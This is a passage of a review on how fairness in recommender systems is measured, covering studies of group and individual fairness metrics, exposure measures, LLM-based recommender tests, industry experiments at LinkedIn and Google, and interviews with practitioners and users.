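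The algebra of parity and accuracy explains why the two aims conflict when tastes differ, but it does not determine how much they conflict. For gender on the film data, Ashokan and Haas's simple shift reached nearly the same independence gap as Kamishima's penalty and left the equity gap unchanged. The pattern reversed for age, where Kamishima's penalty narrowed both gaps and the shift widened the equity gap. A developer who sees one aim worsen should therefore try another method before concluding that the two are incompatible.

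On the film data, Li's re-ranking narrowed the gender gaps in both equity and independence for all four recommenders that Boratto and colleagues tried. The improvement in equity is credible because equity is measured on the recommendation lists themselves, but the improvement in independence is doubtful. The independence gaps ranged from 0.007 to 0.033 before re-ranking, and all four were 0.006 afterwards. On the music data, all four ended at 0.001 for gender and 0.005 for age. This uniformity suggests that the re-ranking step produces scores with a fixed pattern of its own, in which case the independence gap no longer describes the recommender's predictions.

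The largest gains in the comparison came on models that started with high error. On the music data, a method that adds invented users cut the equity gap for gender from 0.145 to 0.029, and a method that filters gender out of the users' vectors cut it from 0.151 to 0.038. The untreated models had RMSEs of 1.490 and 1.609, while the others were between 1.145 and 1.255. Both treatments brought the error down to ordinary levels, so they may mostly have corrected a poor fit, as the value objective may have done on Yao and Huang's simulated courses.

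Boratto and colleagues conclude that few methods reduced unfairness substantially, and that these rarely did so for both aims at once. In the film data, women and the smaller age group, both minorities, got worse lists, while in the music data the smaller groups tended to get better ones. The researchers could not say which method is best because they ran each one only on the recommenders its inventors had used.

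### A violation count with a moving threshold

Replication had not become much easier by 2026. Miró López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing FACTER*, re-examined a method that Fayyazi and colleagues had proposed a year earlier for recommenders built on large language models. Developers often reach such models only through prompts and cannot retrain them, so FACTER changes the prompt. It gives every recommendation a score

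$$S = d + 0.7\,\Delta$$

where $d$ is the distance in meaning between the recommended title and an item the user really chose. $\Delta$ is the largest distance between this recommendation and those for users with similar histories but a different gender, age group or occupation. FACTER first sets a threshold $Q$ that 90% of a calibration sample stays below. Any later recommendation above the threshold counts as a violation.

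Each violation has two effects. FACTER stores it, and when the same pattern has occurred three times among the last 50 violations, it adds an instruction to the prompt, for example to avoid romance films for women. It also moves the threshold:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = 0.95\,Q + 0.05\,S$$

Every violation scores above the threshold $Q$, so $Q$ can only rise. If $Q$ starts at 1 and ten violations score 1.4 each, it ends at 1.16, and a recommendation that scores 1.1 no longer counts as a violation. The number of violations can therefore fall even if the recommendations stay the same.

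Miró López-Feliu and colleagues checked this by also counting violations against a fixed threshold, on film ratings and Amazon reviews. Violations fell consistently under the moving threshold but not under the fixed one, and broader fairness measures did not consistently improve either. When the models had to rank 40 given candidates, a single unchanging instruction to be fair made recommendations about as similar across groups as FACTER's repeated repairs did. The replication was limited by the original paper and code, which left out details or contradicted each other. The Amazon data also contain no demographic information, so the researchers assigned genders and ages at random from the MovieLens distribution. The Amazon results therefore show how stable the method is, not whether real users are disadvantaged. Still, the update formula alone is reason enough to distrust a count of violations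 under a moving threshold.

### Measures of provider exposure

In *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, Raj and Ekstrand (2020) rewrote the many proposed measures of provider exposure in one notation. Most of these measures first weight each place in a list by the attention it attracts. One common scheme gives the first two places a weight of 1, the third 0.63 and the fourth 0.5. If men wrote the first two of four recommended books and women the last two, women have half the places but only 1.13/3.13 = 36% of the exposure.

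The measures differ mainly in what they compare exposure with. Expected exposure disparity is lowest when groups get equal exposure. It is the sum of the groups' squared shares, here 0.36² + 0.64² = 0.54, against 0.5 for equal shares. Expected exposure loss compares each item's exposure with what it would get from a system that ranks items by relevance and shuffles those that are equally relevant. Suppose a woman's book and a man's are equally relevant, and the two places have weights of 1 and 0.5. Shuffling gives each book 0.75 on average. A system that always puts the man's book first gives his 1 and hers 0.5. The loss is the sum of the squared differences, 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, and no fixed order can bring it to zero.

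If women wrote a tenth of the relevant books, these two measures will rank systems differently, and neither is wrong. Other disagreements come from the formulas. A measure that divides one group's exposure by the other's goes to infinity when a list contains nobody from the group in the denominator. Prefix fairness, which is computed from the mix of groups in the top 10, the top 20 and so on, gives a perfect score to any list with fewer than ten items whose group is known. Raj and Ekstrand dropped it from their experiments because it failed so often on missing data and edge cases. Inequity of amortized attention uses the system's own estimates of relevance, which avoids the problem of missing relevance data, but a system with biased estimates scores perfectly if it allocates exposure in proportion to them.

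Raj and Ekstrand then scored four book recommenders on Goodreads data, with women authors as the protected group. They also scored 42 entries to three scholarly search tasks. They compared pairs of measures using a version of Kendall's τ, which is the number of system pairs that both measures put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means reversed ones. Measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. Some of this inconsistency is probably due to chance, because four recommenders form only six pairs, so reversing one pair changes τ by a third.

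Raj and Ekstrand base their recommendations largely on which formulas work on real data, because the experiments did not show which design decisions cause the disagreements. For a single list, they favour attention-weighted rank fairness, which compares each group's exposure with a target that the evaluator sets. For many lists, they recommend expected exposure disparity when the aim is equal exposure, and expected exposure loss when exposure should follow relevance. If relevance data are scarce, they suggest inequity of amortized attention.

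### One recommender, two accuracy gaps

Measures of fairness to users disagree as well, even when they are all based on accuracy. In *FAIRREC*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested four neural recommenders by looking for the largest accuracy gap between any two groups of users, with groups defined by combinations of traits, such as male doctors aged 30. On MovieLens, DeepFM had the smallest gap of the four when accuracy was measured by AUC (0.234) but the largest when it was measured by MRR (0.623).

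In this test, each user had one target film among 50 candidates. AUC is the share of the other 49 that the model ranks below the target. MRR is 1 divided by the target's place, or zero if the target is not in the top five. Moving the target from first to second place lowers AUC from 1 to 0.98 but halves MRR. Moving it from tenth to fortieth lowers AUC from 0.82 to 0.20 but leaves MRR at zero. A model can therefore treat groups alike across the full ranking but differently at the top. The right measure depends on how many items a user will see.

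The size of the gaps needs more caution, because the search covered up to 294 groups among 6,040 users, an average of about 20 per group, and the largest difference among hundreds of small groups will be large even if the model treats everyone alike. When Guo and colleagues left out groups with less than 1% of the users, DeepFM's gaps shrank to 0.067 for AUC and 0.205 for MRR. DeepFM still had the smallest AUC gap and the largest MRR gap, so the reversal doesn't depend on tiny groups, though its AUC gap was only 0.0016 smaller than the next model's. No model was the fairest on all five measures, which were AUC, MRR, NDCG, the variety of recommendations and the match with a user's taste for popular items.

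### Formulas that cannot reach their own range

Rampisela made the most systematic search for faulty formulas, covering more than 29 measures in six papers. Many of these measures assess how evenly a system spreads exposure over individual items. Several share a basic defect: their stated range is 0 to 1, but at least one of those two scores is impossible whatever the system recommends.

The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, can be misleading when a recommender cannot reach the ends of its scale. The index is 0 when every item gets the same exposure and approaches 1 when a single item gets all of it. Suppose five users each get ten recommendations from a catalogue of 100 items. The most even outcome shows 50 items once and the other 50 never, which gives an index of 0.5. The least even outcome shows all five users the same ten items, which gives 0.9. A score of 0.6 is therefore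 close to the best attainable result, although it falls in the worse half of the scale from 0 to 1. Rampisela's correction maps the attainable extremes to 0 and 1, which turns 0.6 into 0.25.

Other measures fail in the same small example for different reasons:

- The fraction of satisfied items counts items that get at least an equal share of the places, rounded down. An equal share here is half a place, which rounds down to zero, so every item passes and every system gets a perfect score.
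- Qualification fairness ignores how often an item appears, so an item shown to one user counts as much as an item shown to all five.
- Entropy uses the logarithm of each item's share of exposure, which is undefined for the 50 or more items that nobody sees. Rampisela redefined the measure for such cases.

Even when a measure can be computed, its scores may cover only a small part of its possible range. In one published comparison, two measures that range from 0 to 1 were applied to the same systems. One gave scores between 0 and 0.04, and the other gave scores between 0.6 and 1. A reader who takes 0 as perfectly fair would judge the systems nearly ideal by the first measure and poor by the second. Such scores can be used to rank systems but not to determine whether any single system is fair.

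Rampisela also examined joint measures, which combine an item's exposure with its relevance to users. Inequity of amortized attention tends to rank models much like accuracy measures do, while others, such as mean max envy, tend to rank them like measures of exposure alone. An evaluator who picks one joint measure may therefore be measuring mostly accuracy or mostly exposure without realising it.

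In her guidelines, she uses these findings to recommend choosing measures according to whether the evaluator has the full ranking, the relevance of items below the top of the list, and the number of relevant items per user. Of the joint measures she studied, only mean max envy and one form of the IFD measure need none of this information, and both took more than a minute to compute on large datasets. She advises against reporting two measures that nearly always agree and recommends scoring fairness and relevance separately instead of relying on the existing joint measures.

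### Fair to groups, unfair to individuals

Earlier studies scored group fairness and individual fairness with different formulas, so readers could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the recommendations or the formulas. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formulas to both. It tested four language models of seven to nine billion parameters as recommenders of films, jobs and music, with two prompts each, and measured how unequally accuracy was distributed among groups or among users.

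In one example from the data, a group of 11 users had an average NDCG of 0.546 and a group of 901 had 0.471. The Gini index was 0.037 between the groups and 0.446 across the individuals. These groups were hand-picked, but the index is also lower between groups than across individuals more widely. With no demographic details in the prompt, the most accurate model on films had an index of 0.130 across 12 combinations of gender, age and occupation, and 0.705 across users.

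Part of that second figure comes from sparse test data. Only 38% of users had any film from their test data among their ten recommendations, so the other 62% scored zero, which alone makes the index at least 0.62. Some of those users may have received good films that they hadn't rated. Averaging over a group removes much of this noise, as it does for value unfairness, but it also removes real differences between members, which the study cannot separate from the noise.

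No individual measure ranked the models similarly enough to a group measure to replace it; the study's threshold was a τ of at least 0.9. The clearest conflict was between two individual measures, standard deviation and the Gini index. Job recommendations from one version of the Llama model had the smallest standard deviation (0.090) but the largest Gini index (0.985). They were also the least accurate, with an average NDCG of 0.012. Standard deviation measures absolute differences between users, which are small when nearly everyone scores zero. The Gini index measures relative differences, which are very large in that case because a few users have almost all of the total. Evaluators who use standard deviation therefore need to check accuracy too, because the least accurate system may look the fairest.

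Neither formula accounts for how similar two users are. Rampisela's thesis proposes a measure that multiplies the difference in each pair of users' accuracy scores by their similarity, then averages the results over all pairs. Two users with scores of 0.8 and 0.3 contribute 0.45 if their similarity is 0.9, but only 0.05 if it is 0.1. An older measure, which checks whether similar users get similar items, would rate identical lists for two similar users as fair even if only one of them liked the items. The new measure avoids that problem, but someone still has to decide what makes two users similar.

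### Distance to the Pareto frontier

The model that scores best on fairness is often not the one that scores best on relevance. In *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier*, Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2025) propose a joint score that compares each model with the best compromises the data allow. Fairness here means even exposure for individual items.

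The calculation starts from the test data, which record what users liked. An algorithm first builds the most relevant lists possible. It then replaces the most exposed item with one of the least exposed, one list at a time, and measures relevance and fairness after each change. It stops when exposure is as even as it can be. These pairs of measurements approximate the Pareto frontier. The evaluator picks a reference point on the frontier, such as the point halfway along its length, and ranks the model closest to that point highest.

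In the researchers' example, higher is better on both scales and the halfway point is (0.766, 0.766), with relevance first:

| Model | Relevance | Fairness | Average | Distance to the reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.550 | 0.582 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.425 | 0.578 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.376 |

The distance for A is $\sqrt{(0.766-0.2)^2+(0.766-0.9)^2} = 0.582$. A simple average ranks A first, although A's recommendations are mostly irrelevant. The distance ranks C first because squaring gives one large shortfall more weight than two moderate ones.

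The score can rank a fairer model below a less fair one with the same relevance. For example, a model with relevance 0.5 and fairness 0.766 has a distance of 0.266. A model with the same relevance and a fairness of 0.9 has a larger distance, 0.298, because its fairness is above the reference point's. Before comparing distances, an evaluator should therefore discard every model for which another is at least as good on both scales and better on one.

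Rampisela and colleagues applied the method to 16 combinations of recommender and re-ranking method on each of six datasets. Averaging chose a different best model than their method did in 29% of the comparisons, ranging from 0% on Amazon beauty products to 58% on Last.fm. The two methods agree most where all models have similarly low relevance, because fairness then determines both scores.

Existing joint measures did not consistently agree with the distance. Inequity of amortized attention tended to reverse the distance's ranking on a collection of short videos (τ between −0.60 and −0.35). AI-F agreed best overall, but its τ ranged from −0.12 to 0.98. Rampisela and colleagues take this as a reason not to use any of the existing joint measures, but much of the disagreement comes from different aims. Under inequity of amortized attention, exposure should be proportional to relevance, whereas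 the distance favors equal exposure for every item and counts relevance separately. A provider of niche films could therefore get a fair share of exposure under the proportional standard but far too little under the equal one.

The distance also varies with the pair of measures used to compute it. On Last.fm, with NDCG for relevance, the agreement between AI-F and the distance was 0.48, 0.40 or 0.07, depending on which of three formulas was used for even exposure. Part of the inconsistency therefore comes from the new score, and an evaluator who adopts it has to justify the formulas as well as the reference point.

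### Recommenders built on large language models

*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* sorts fairness tests for language-model recommenders into four families. The first checks whether recommendations change when the prompt mentions gender or another sensitive attribute. The second measures how well recommendations satisfy users' preferences, and the third measures how exposure is distributed among items and providers. The fourth contains tests for particular domains, such as jobs or political content. Scores from different families are not comparable. For example, a model that gives the same list to a woman and a man with the same history passes the first kind of test, even if the list matches neither user's preferences.

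*Stairway to Fairness* reports that adding users' demographic details to the prompt generally had little effect on accuracy or fairness scores. The exception was a Mistral model, whose NDCG on music data fell from 0.310 to 0.208. But in an August 2026 benchmark, changing one such detail often replaced much of the recommended list. Both findings can be true because many different lists can be about equally accurate.

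For that benchmark, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *Fair on the Surface?*, wrote pairs of prompts with the same history of books, films or games, differing only in one detail, such as whether the user is a woman or a man. They gave each pair to six open-weight models and measured two shifts. The output shift compares the two lists of ten recommendations, with more weight on the top places, and ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. The hidden shift compares the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing each prompt. It is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two representations, averaged over four depths in the network.

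For films, the output shift averaged 0.453 for gender, 0.631 for age and 0.707 for race. These shifts are large, but any change of wording can alter a list that a language model writes freely. The main results don't compare them with the shift from an edit unrelated to demographics, so they don't show how much of the change is due to the demographic detail.

The internal shift and the shift in recommendations were only weakly related. Their rank correlation across users averaged between 0.040 and 0.224, depending on the domain and attribute. Lu and colleagues say that it rarely exceeded 0.22, but it did so in 10 of the 54 individual cases and reached 0.379 in one. Some users got stable lists despite a comparatively large internal change, which a test of outputs alone cannot detect. This is not necessarily unfair. Adding the word "woman" to a prompt will change how the model represents it,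 but if the list stays the same, the user has lost nothing yet. The concern is more that the internal change might affect recommendations with another prompt or after further training.

Lu and colleagues also tried to remove the difference from inside the models by deleting the direction in the representations that separates women from men. This reduced the internal difference but made the outputs less stable. In a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the hidden shift for films fell by a factor of about eight, while the output shift rose from 0.359 to 0.764. In a smaller Qwen model, the hidden shift also fell while the output shift rose, from 0.400 to 0.499 for films and from 0.381 to 0.588 for books. Lu and colleagues list three more cases with the same outcome, but those figures are estimates and add no evidence. The three measured cases show that a smaller hidden shift does not guarantee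 more consistent recommendations.

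## What companies measure and what their staff and users report

Offline tests score recommendations against past behaviour, so they can't show how people would respond to a fairer list. A company can find out by showing the fairer list to some users and comparing the results with everyone else's. LinkedIn and Google have published such tests, and they tried to reduce different forms of unfairness.

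### Representative candidate lists at LinkedIn

LinkedIn Recruiter is a search tool for employers. A recruiter searches for, say, sales associates in Anchorage, and the tool ranks the members who match. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn changed the ranking so that the top results have about the same gender mix as all the matching members. If 40% of the matching members are women, the top 10 should include at least four women.

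Their main measure is skew:

$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln\frac{\text{share of gender } g \text{ in the top } k}{\text{share of gender } g \text{ among all matching members}}$$

A skew of zero means a gender has its expected share, and a negative skew means it has less. If women are 40% of the matches but 20% of the top 100, their skew is −0.69. MinSkew is the lowest skew of any gender.

LinkedIn left the scoring model unchanged and reordered its results one place at a time. Each gender's minimum is its expected share of the places so far, rounded down, and its maximum is the same figure rounded up. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to its highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate whose gender is still below its maximum. If 40% of the matches are women and the model scores the best few men above every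 woman, the first, second and fourth places go to men, and the third and fifth go to women.

Geyik and colleagues preferred reordering to a training penalty because reordering works with any model and can run last, after other software has removed people who already work for the recruiter's company. They chose this target partly because customers wanted diverse candidates and partly because the target is easy to explain.

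In 2018, LinkedIn showed the reordered results to half of its Recruiter users in a three-week test with hundreds of thousands of users.

| Result | Original ranking | Reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | – | within 1% of the original |
| Messages that got a positive reply | – | within 1% of the original |

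A MinSkew of −0.259 means the worse-off gender typically had about 77% of its expected share, or about 55% if the score was calculated with base-10 logarithms. Base 10 is possible because a worked example in the paper gives the natural logarithm of 0.5 as about −0.3, which is the base-10 value. Either way, reordering removed nearly all of the shortfall, and LinkedIn then adopted it for all Recruiter users.

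The rise from 33% to 95% mainly confirms that the software worked as designed, because the algorithm enforces the same minimum that defines a representative result. The message counts are better evidence of how people responded. Recruiters contacted about as many candidates as before and got about as many positive replies. But these totals combine both genders, so they don't show whether women received more messages or got more jobs.

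The target also treats everyone who matches a search as equally qualified. If recruiters search for a job title that few women have held, a list with the same proportion of women as the matches will contain few women.

### A new default in 2023

Four years later, LinkedIn described a different default in *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023). Under this default, models that allocate scarce opportunities, such as places in a candidate list, must satisfy predictive parity. Predictive parity is essentially calibration within groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. For people who receive recommendations, LinkedIn instead checks that quality meets a minimum standard for every group.

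The 2019 reordering changes who appears in a list even if the scores are equally accurate for both genders, so it now counts as "product equity", a separate category for deliberate efforts to improve outcomes. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues argue that engineers can't be expected to know enough about a product's social context to trade one kind of fairness against another. Engineers therefore get a single default, predictive parity, and decisions about representation belong to a wider product strategy. The researchers concede that predictive parity can preserve the status quo and call this a conscious choice.

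They tested the default on People Also Viewed, a list of profiles that LinkedIn shows next to the one a member is reading. Women in the list led to more new connections than men with the same score, so the model was underrating them. The researchers first looked for a remedy that didn't use gender, and compared several options offline:

| Change to the model | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|
| None | 13.3% |
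| Many more features, without gender | 13.1% |
| Best automatic selection of features | 10.7% |
| Gender as a feature | 2.8% |
| Separate adjustment of men's and women's scores | 0% |

The adjustment in the last row replaces each person's score with the actual success rate of people of the same gender who had that score. If women with a score of 0.10 succeed 12% of the time, their score becomes 0.12. The gap had appeared even though the model was not given gender, and closing it required using gender explicitly.

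In a live test, the adjusted scores narrowed the gap, and members clicked on or otherwise acted on the recommended profiles 2% more often. A gain is plausible here because the adjustment corrects an error.

Higher scores also make women more visible, which could lead to harassment, so Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues compared women's responses with and without the adjusted model. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests with it and 20.3% without it. They replied to slightly fewer messages (30.6% against 31.3%) and reported about 46 unwanted requests per million instead of 47. The researchers concluded that the change had no harmful side effects.

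That conclusion is stronger than the figures support. They have no margins of error, and because the test divided viewers rather than the people shown, the same woman could appear under both models. The researchers call the comparison a heuristic. The number of unwanted requests can also rise while their rate falls. If women received 10% more requests, a 2% lower rate of unwanted ones would still mean about 8% more unwanted requests.

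Predictive parity has another weakness similar to the observation bias described earlier. A group that has rarely used the platform gets low scores, so its members seldom appear and have little chance to prove the scores wrong. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues propose setting aside perhaps 5% of sessions to show people who may be qualified but for whom the platform lacks data. They illustrate the idea with invented numbers and report no test of it.

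### Pairs of items at Google

Google was concerned that its recommender might rank some items too low even for users who wanted them. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied a sensitive group of items, which they don't name, that makes up about 0.2% of the catalogue. Their measure, pairwise accuracy, is how often the model ranks the clicked item higher when a user clicked only one of two relevant items. They consider the model fair if this accuracy is the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to. They compare clicked items that users engaged with equally after clicking, so that the measure doesn't reward clickbait.

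They calculate accuracy separately for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups, because two lists can have the same overall accuracy but differ in how they rank one group against the other. Suppose one list runs A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 and the user clicks A1, while another runs A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 and the user clicks B1. In both lists, the clicked item is above two of the other five, so overall accuracy is the same. But A1 is above two of the three B items in the first list, whereas B1 is below every A item in the second.

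Ordinary click records would distort such a measure, because people click more on items near the top and can't click on items they never see. So for a small share of requests, Google put two randomly chosen relevant items in second and third place, in random order, and recorded any click. This gave Google evidence about items that the model would normally have ranked low. The offline datasets in earlier sections lack such evidence.

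Beutel and colleagues used half of these pairs to train the model and the other half to evaluate it. They added a penalty to the loss equal to the size of the correlation between the clicked item's group and the margin by which the model scores that item above the other one. Google knew the group of only a small percentage of items, so it could not have reordered finished lists as LinkedIn did. It could use a training penalty because that needs group labels only for the training pairs.

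The table shows how much more accurate the model was when the clicked item came from outside the sensitive group.

| Pairs compared | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| From different groups (targeted) | 35.6% | 2.6% |
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| From the same group | 14.9% | 16.7% |

The penalty nearly closed the gap it targeted, but the gap within groups, which it didn't target, grew slightly. This second gap is at least partly harmless, because items in the small group resemble one another and so are harder to rank. The gap largely disappeared when the researchers left out very similar pairs.

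Part of the improvement came from lower accuracy for the other items in mixed pairs, which Ekstrand and Pera worry gap penalties can cause. The drop can reasonably be defended here because accuracy for those items fell only to about its level in same-group pairs. This suggests that the old model had gained accuracy on them by ranking the sensitive group lower by default.

Most of the live experiments found no change in overall engagement. This is weak evidence that the correction did no harm, since a change to 0.2% of items could hardly move the total. The pairwise scores cover only the final ranking. Other software first picks the relevant items, and if it seldom picks any from the sensitive group, the scores won't show the problem.

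Google's results also show a conflict with predictive parity, LinkedIn's later default. Before the correction, Google's model ranked the sensitive group's items above others about as often as users preferred them, so it was roughly calibrated. Afterwards, it ranked them above others more often than users preferred them. In an extreme example from Beutel and colleagues, a model that predicts only each group's average click rate is calibrated but always ranks one group first. A company that required only predictive parity could therefore accept the kind of ranking Google set out to correct.

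### Race estimates at LinkedIn and Meta

LinkedIn's two live tests covered only gender. Race is harder to check because only about 6% of its US members have stated theirs. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, describe the system that LinkedIn now uses. It takes a member's surname and location and uses US census data to estimate the probability that the member belongs to each of six racial or ethnic groups. Each user then counts towards every group's average in proportion to these probabilities:

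$$\overline{\text{NDCG}}_g = \frac{\sum_q p_{q,g}\,\text{NDCG}_q}{\sum_q p_{q,g}}$$

Here $q$ is one user's request for recommendations and $p_{q,g}$ is the probability that the user belongs to group $g$. Encryption prevents the team that holds the estimates from seeing individual members' test results, and it prevents the product team from seeing the estimates. The software deletes the individual data afterwards.

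Osoba and colleagues found no statistically significant bias in either of the two live systems they tested. The first, which seems to recommend jobs, had similar NDCG scores for all six groups. The second ranks members. To test it, they compared neighbours in the list who came from different groups and checked whether the lower-ranked person was more relevant on average. They combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into one group because comparing every pair of groups would have required much more data. They found no sign that this group ranked too high or too low in the top six places.

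These results don't show that the systems treat groups equally. Uncertain estimates of group membership make gaps look smaller. Suppose the true NDCG is 0.50 for one group and 0.40 for another, but a fifth of the weight in each group's average comes from members of the other. The measured scores are then 0.48 and 0.42, so a gap of 0.10 appears as 0.06. LinkedIn also counts bias as low whenever the groups' confidence intervals overlap, and overlap is more likely with less data.

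In the job results, every group's NDCG was below 80% of the average for the full test data, which would be impossible if the groups made up all of those data. Osoba and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the measurement leaves out members outside the United States and in some US states with their own privacy laws. If so, the system works worse for the members included in the measurement than for those left out, and a test that only compares the six groups with one another can't detect this difference.

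The neighbour test is also lenient. Suppose members of group A who rank directly above members of group B are on average 0.02 more relevant than them, while members of B who rank directly above members of A are 0.10 more relevant. The ranking passes because both differences are positive, even though members of B may have to be more relevant to get the same rank.

Meta also estimates race from surnames and locations. It uses the estimates in its Variance Reduction System, which it built for housing adverts under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department. Osoba and colleagues explain that Meta protects privacy by adding random noise to the combined results and relies on help from outside organisations. LinkedIn adds noise earlier, to the records of members who stated their race.

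### How practitioners choose

Companies write papers about their choice of measure after making it, and usually after it has worked. The process looks less orderly in interviews with staff. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 11 people who build recommenders at seven technology companies, each with more than a billion customers a year. The researchers recruited them through social media, their own contacts and referrals, and interviewed them over three weeks in 2022. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and began with general questions about work, so that the researchers could see how central fairness was before they raised it.

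Few participants chose measures from the research literature. Participants started with intuition and measures from their own earlier projects, and a typical project ended with more than five new measures. About half had trouble reusing their company's older measures because nobody had documented them. One participant had found little of use in published research but admitted they'd had hardly any time to look.

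Lack of time affected most of the participants' decisions. All 11 spent at most 10% of their working time on fairness, and most were neutral about spending more. Fairness problems rarely counted as emergencies, unlike a system that had stopped working. Lack of time also creates conflicts between objectives that are mathematically compatible. One participant had to ensure parity for job seekers in one region and check that advertisers elsewhere followed several sets of rules. A system could do both, but the staff still had to decide which to work on first.

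When interests conflicted, participants had no standard procedure for deciding whose should come first. They also had to consider far more groups than the two used in most experiments. Some described thousands of groups, most with too little data to enforce any fairness goal.

Feedback from users makes testing harder. Before launch, a team must guess how people will react to the recommendations. After launch, it finds problems it hadn't expected and corrects them with new data, which the recommender has already influenced. One participant acknowledged that this could confirm existing biases. Another avoided applying published fairness methods to a live system because a large fall in performance would be "a disaster". LinkedIn's and Google's live tests provide more direct evidence about this risk than offline results do.

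Fairness specialists usually got involved after launch, used unfamiliar terms and sometimes commented on outdated designs. Most participants could decide for themselves whether to follow the advice. One said their team would normally just remove a feature if asked, but would need a broader discussion about anything that took a lot of work. Legal teams got involved at the start and gave clear answers, and participants found them much easier to work with. A fairness goal may therefore have a better chance if someone states it as a definite requirement before development begins.

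Eleven volunteers can't show how common any of this is, and Yan and colleagues heard only the engineers' side of the disagreements. Their findings agree with other interview studies, though. Smith and Beattie (2022), in *RecSys Fairness Metrics*, drew on early interviews for a tool to help practitioners choose a measure. They found that people needed practical instructions and help working out what they wanted to achieve. A team in a hurry may just pick a measure, although each one involves further decisions about whom to compare, at which stage of the system, and against what target. The choice of target can change the fairness goal itself. In LinkedIn's skew formula, for example, comparing with members who match a search brings the goal close to equal opportunity for qualified people, while comparing with all members makes it demographic parity.

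Smith and Beattie later worked with Henriette Cramer on a fuller interview study at a commercial recommender. Yan and colleagues report that its participants struggled to decide whose interests to put first and whether to measure all recommendations or only the top few. The FAIRREC experiments described earlier show that which model looks fairest can depend on the second choice.

*Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025) brings together five studies with more than 100 participants, including staff at Spotify and the lending site Kiva. Smith uses "pragmatic fairness" to describe how business constraints lead practitioners to an imperfect but satisfactory evaluation.

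### What creators and dating-app users want

The people whose work or profiles a system recommends seldom help choose its fairness measures. For *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) held four online focus groups with 13 such people. Six posted videos, art or other content on platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, and seven used dating apps. Participants described unfair experiences, wrote fairness goals and then designed measures, specifying the data required and the score that would count as fair.

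The creators mostly complained of too little exposure. They thought platforms favoured accounts with many followers, and some had seen their posts suppressed or removed without explanation. The dating-app users were more worried about exposure to the wrong people. Two who had excluded men from their preferences kept getting likes from men, and another participant received a racist message from someone outside his stated preferences. The exposure measures in earlier sections count every view as a benefit, so they would score some of these experiences as improvements.

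The measures participants proposed reflected this difference. One creator wanted average exposure to be within 5% across demographic groups. One dating-app user wanted a count of how often the app shows people profiles they would never consider, and another wanted a profile to reach at least 50–60% of the people its owner hopes to meet. Creators and dating-app users also both asked for transparency, which isn't a gap between groups. One participant said that explaining the algorithm would make an app seem fairer even if it wasn't. A company that judged fairness by users' impressions could therefore improve its results without treating anyone better.

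Some preferences conflicted. An illustrator wanted Instagram to ban AI-generated art because it copied artists' work and drew views away from them. Another participant made such art and thought suppressing it would be unfair. An exposure formula can't settle this because the two disagree about who deserves exposure. Dating-app users wanted apps to show a wider range of people to counter discrimination, but they feared this would expose transgender users and others to abuse.

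Participants also doubted that a good score would mean fair treatment. One worried that developers would stop caring once they reached their target score. Another pointed out that a platform could reach the target by becoming so hostile that the disadvantaged group left. Suppose half the members of a small group get recommendations worth 0.8 and half get 0.2, while the majority averages 0.8. The gap between the two groups' averages is 0.3. If the badly served half leaves, the gap falls to zero, although nobody's recommendations have improved. A company would notice this only if it also tracked how many people in each group leave.

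The study had only 13 participants, most of them white women, so it can't show how widespread these views are. Many participants also didn't know how the algorithms worked, so they could not be sure that a recommender had caused what they experienced. The study is more useful for finding harms that a company's measures leave out. LinkedIn's check on unwanted connection requests shows that a company can measure at least some of these harms.

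Users may not want fairer recommendations. Yan and colleagues cite user studies in which people often preferred gender-biased recommendations to corrected ones, even when they knew about the bias. Like ratings, these preferences may partly reflect how people were steered in the past.

Such preferences matter commercially because a company that judges a correction by clicks may reject one that loses them. LinkedIn and Google saw no such loss, but they changed which candidates and items people saw and did not try to make a user's recommendations depend less on that user's own gender. Their results give little indication of how women and men would respond to changes such as removing stereotypes from career suggestions.

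## How to pick the form of unfairness that matters in an application

Yao and Huang leave the choice of objective to practitioners. Six questions narrow it down:

1. Who can the recommendations harm?
2. Does a missed recommendation cost more than an unwanted one?
3. Should the system respect group differences in recorded preferences, or correct them?
4. Do users see predicted ratings or ranked lists?
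5. What data about group membership exist?
6. What does the law require?

The questions about harm come first because a developer who starts with the available data will tend to measure whatever is convenient. Legal questions come last because the law seldom specifies a fairness measure, although it can rule out some remedies.

### Who bears the harm, and from which mistake

Harm to users calls for a measure of prediction error or list quality, and harm to providers calls for a measure of exposure. In a search tool for recruiters, for example, the job seekers are the items, so unfairness to them should be measured by exposure. Some problems involve both kinds of harm and need a measure for each. One Spotify practitioner, whom Smith interviewed, wanted to know whether recommendations reinforced stereotypes about countries. The practitioner first looked for a measure of fairness to listeners,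 then realised that musicians from those countries could suffer too.

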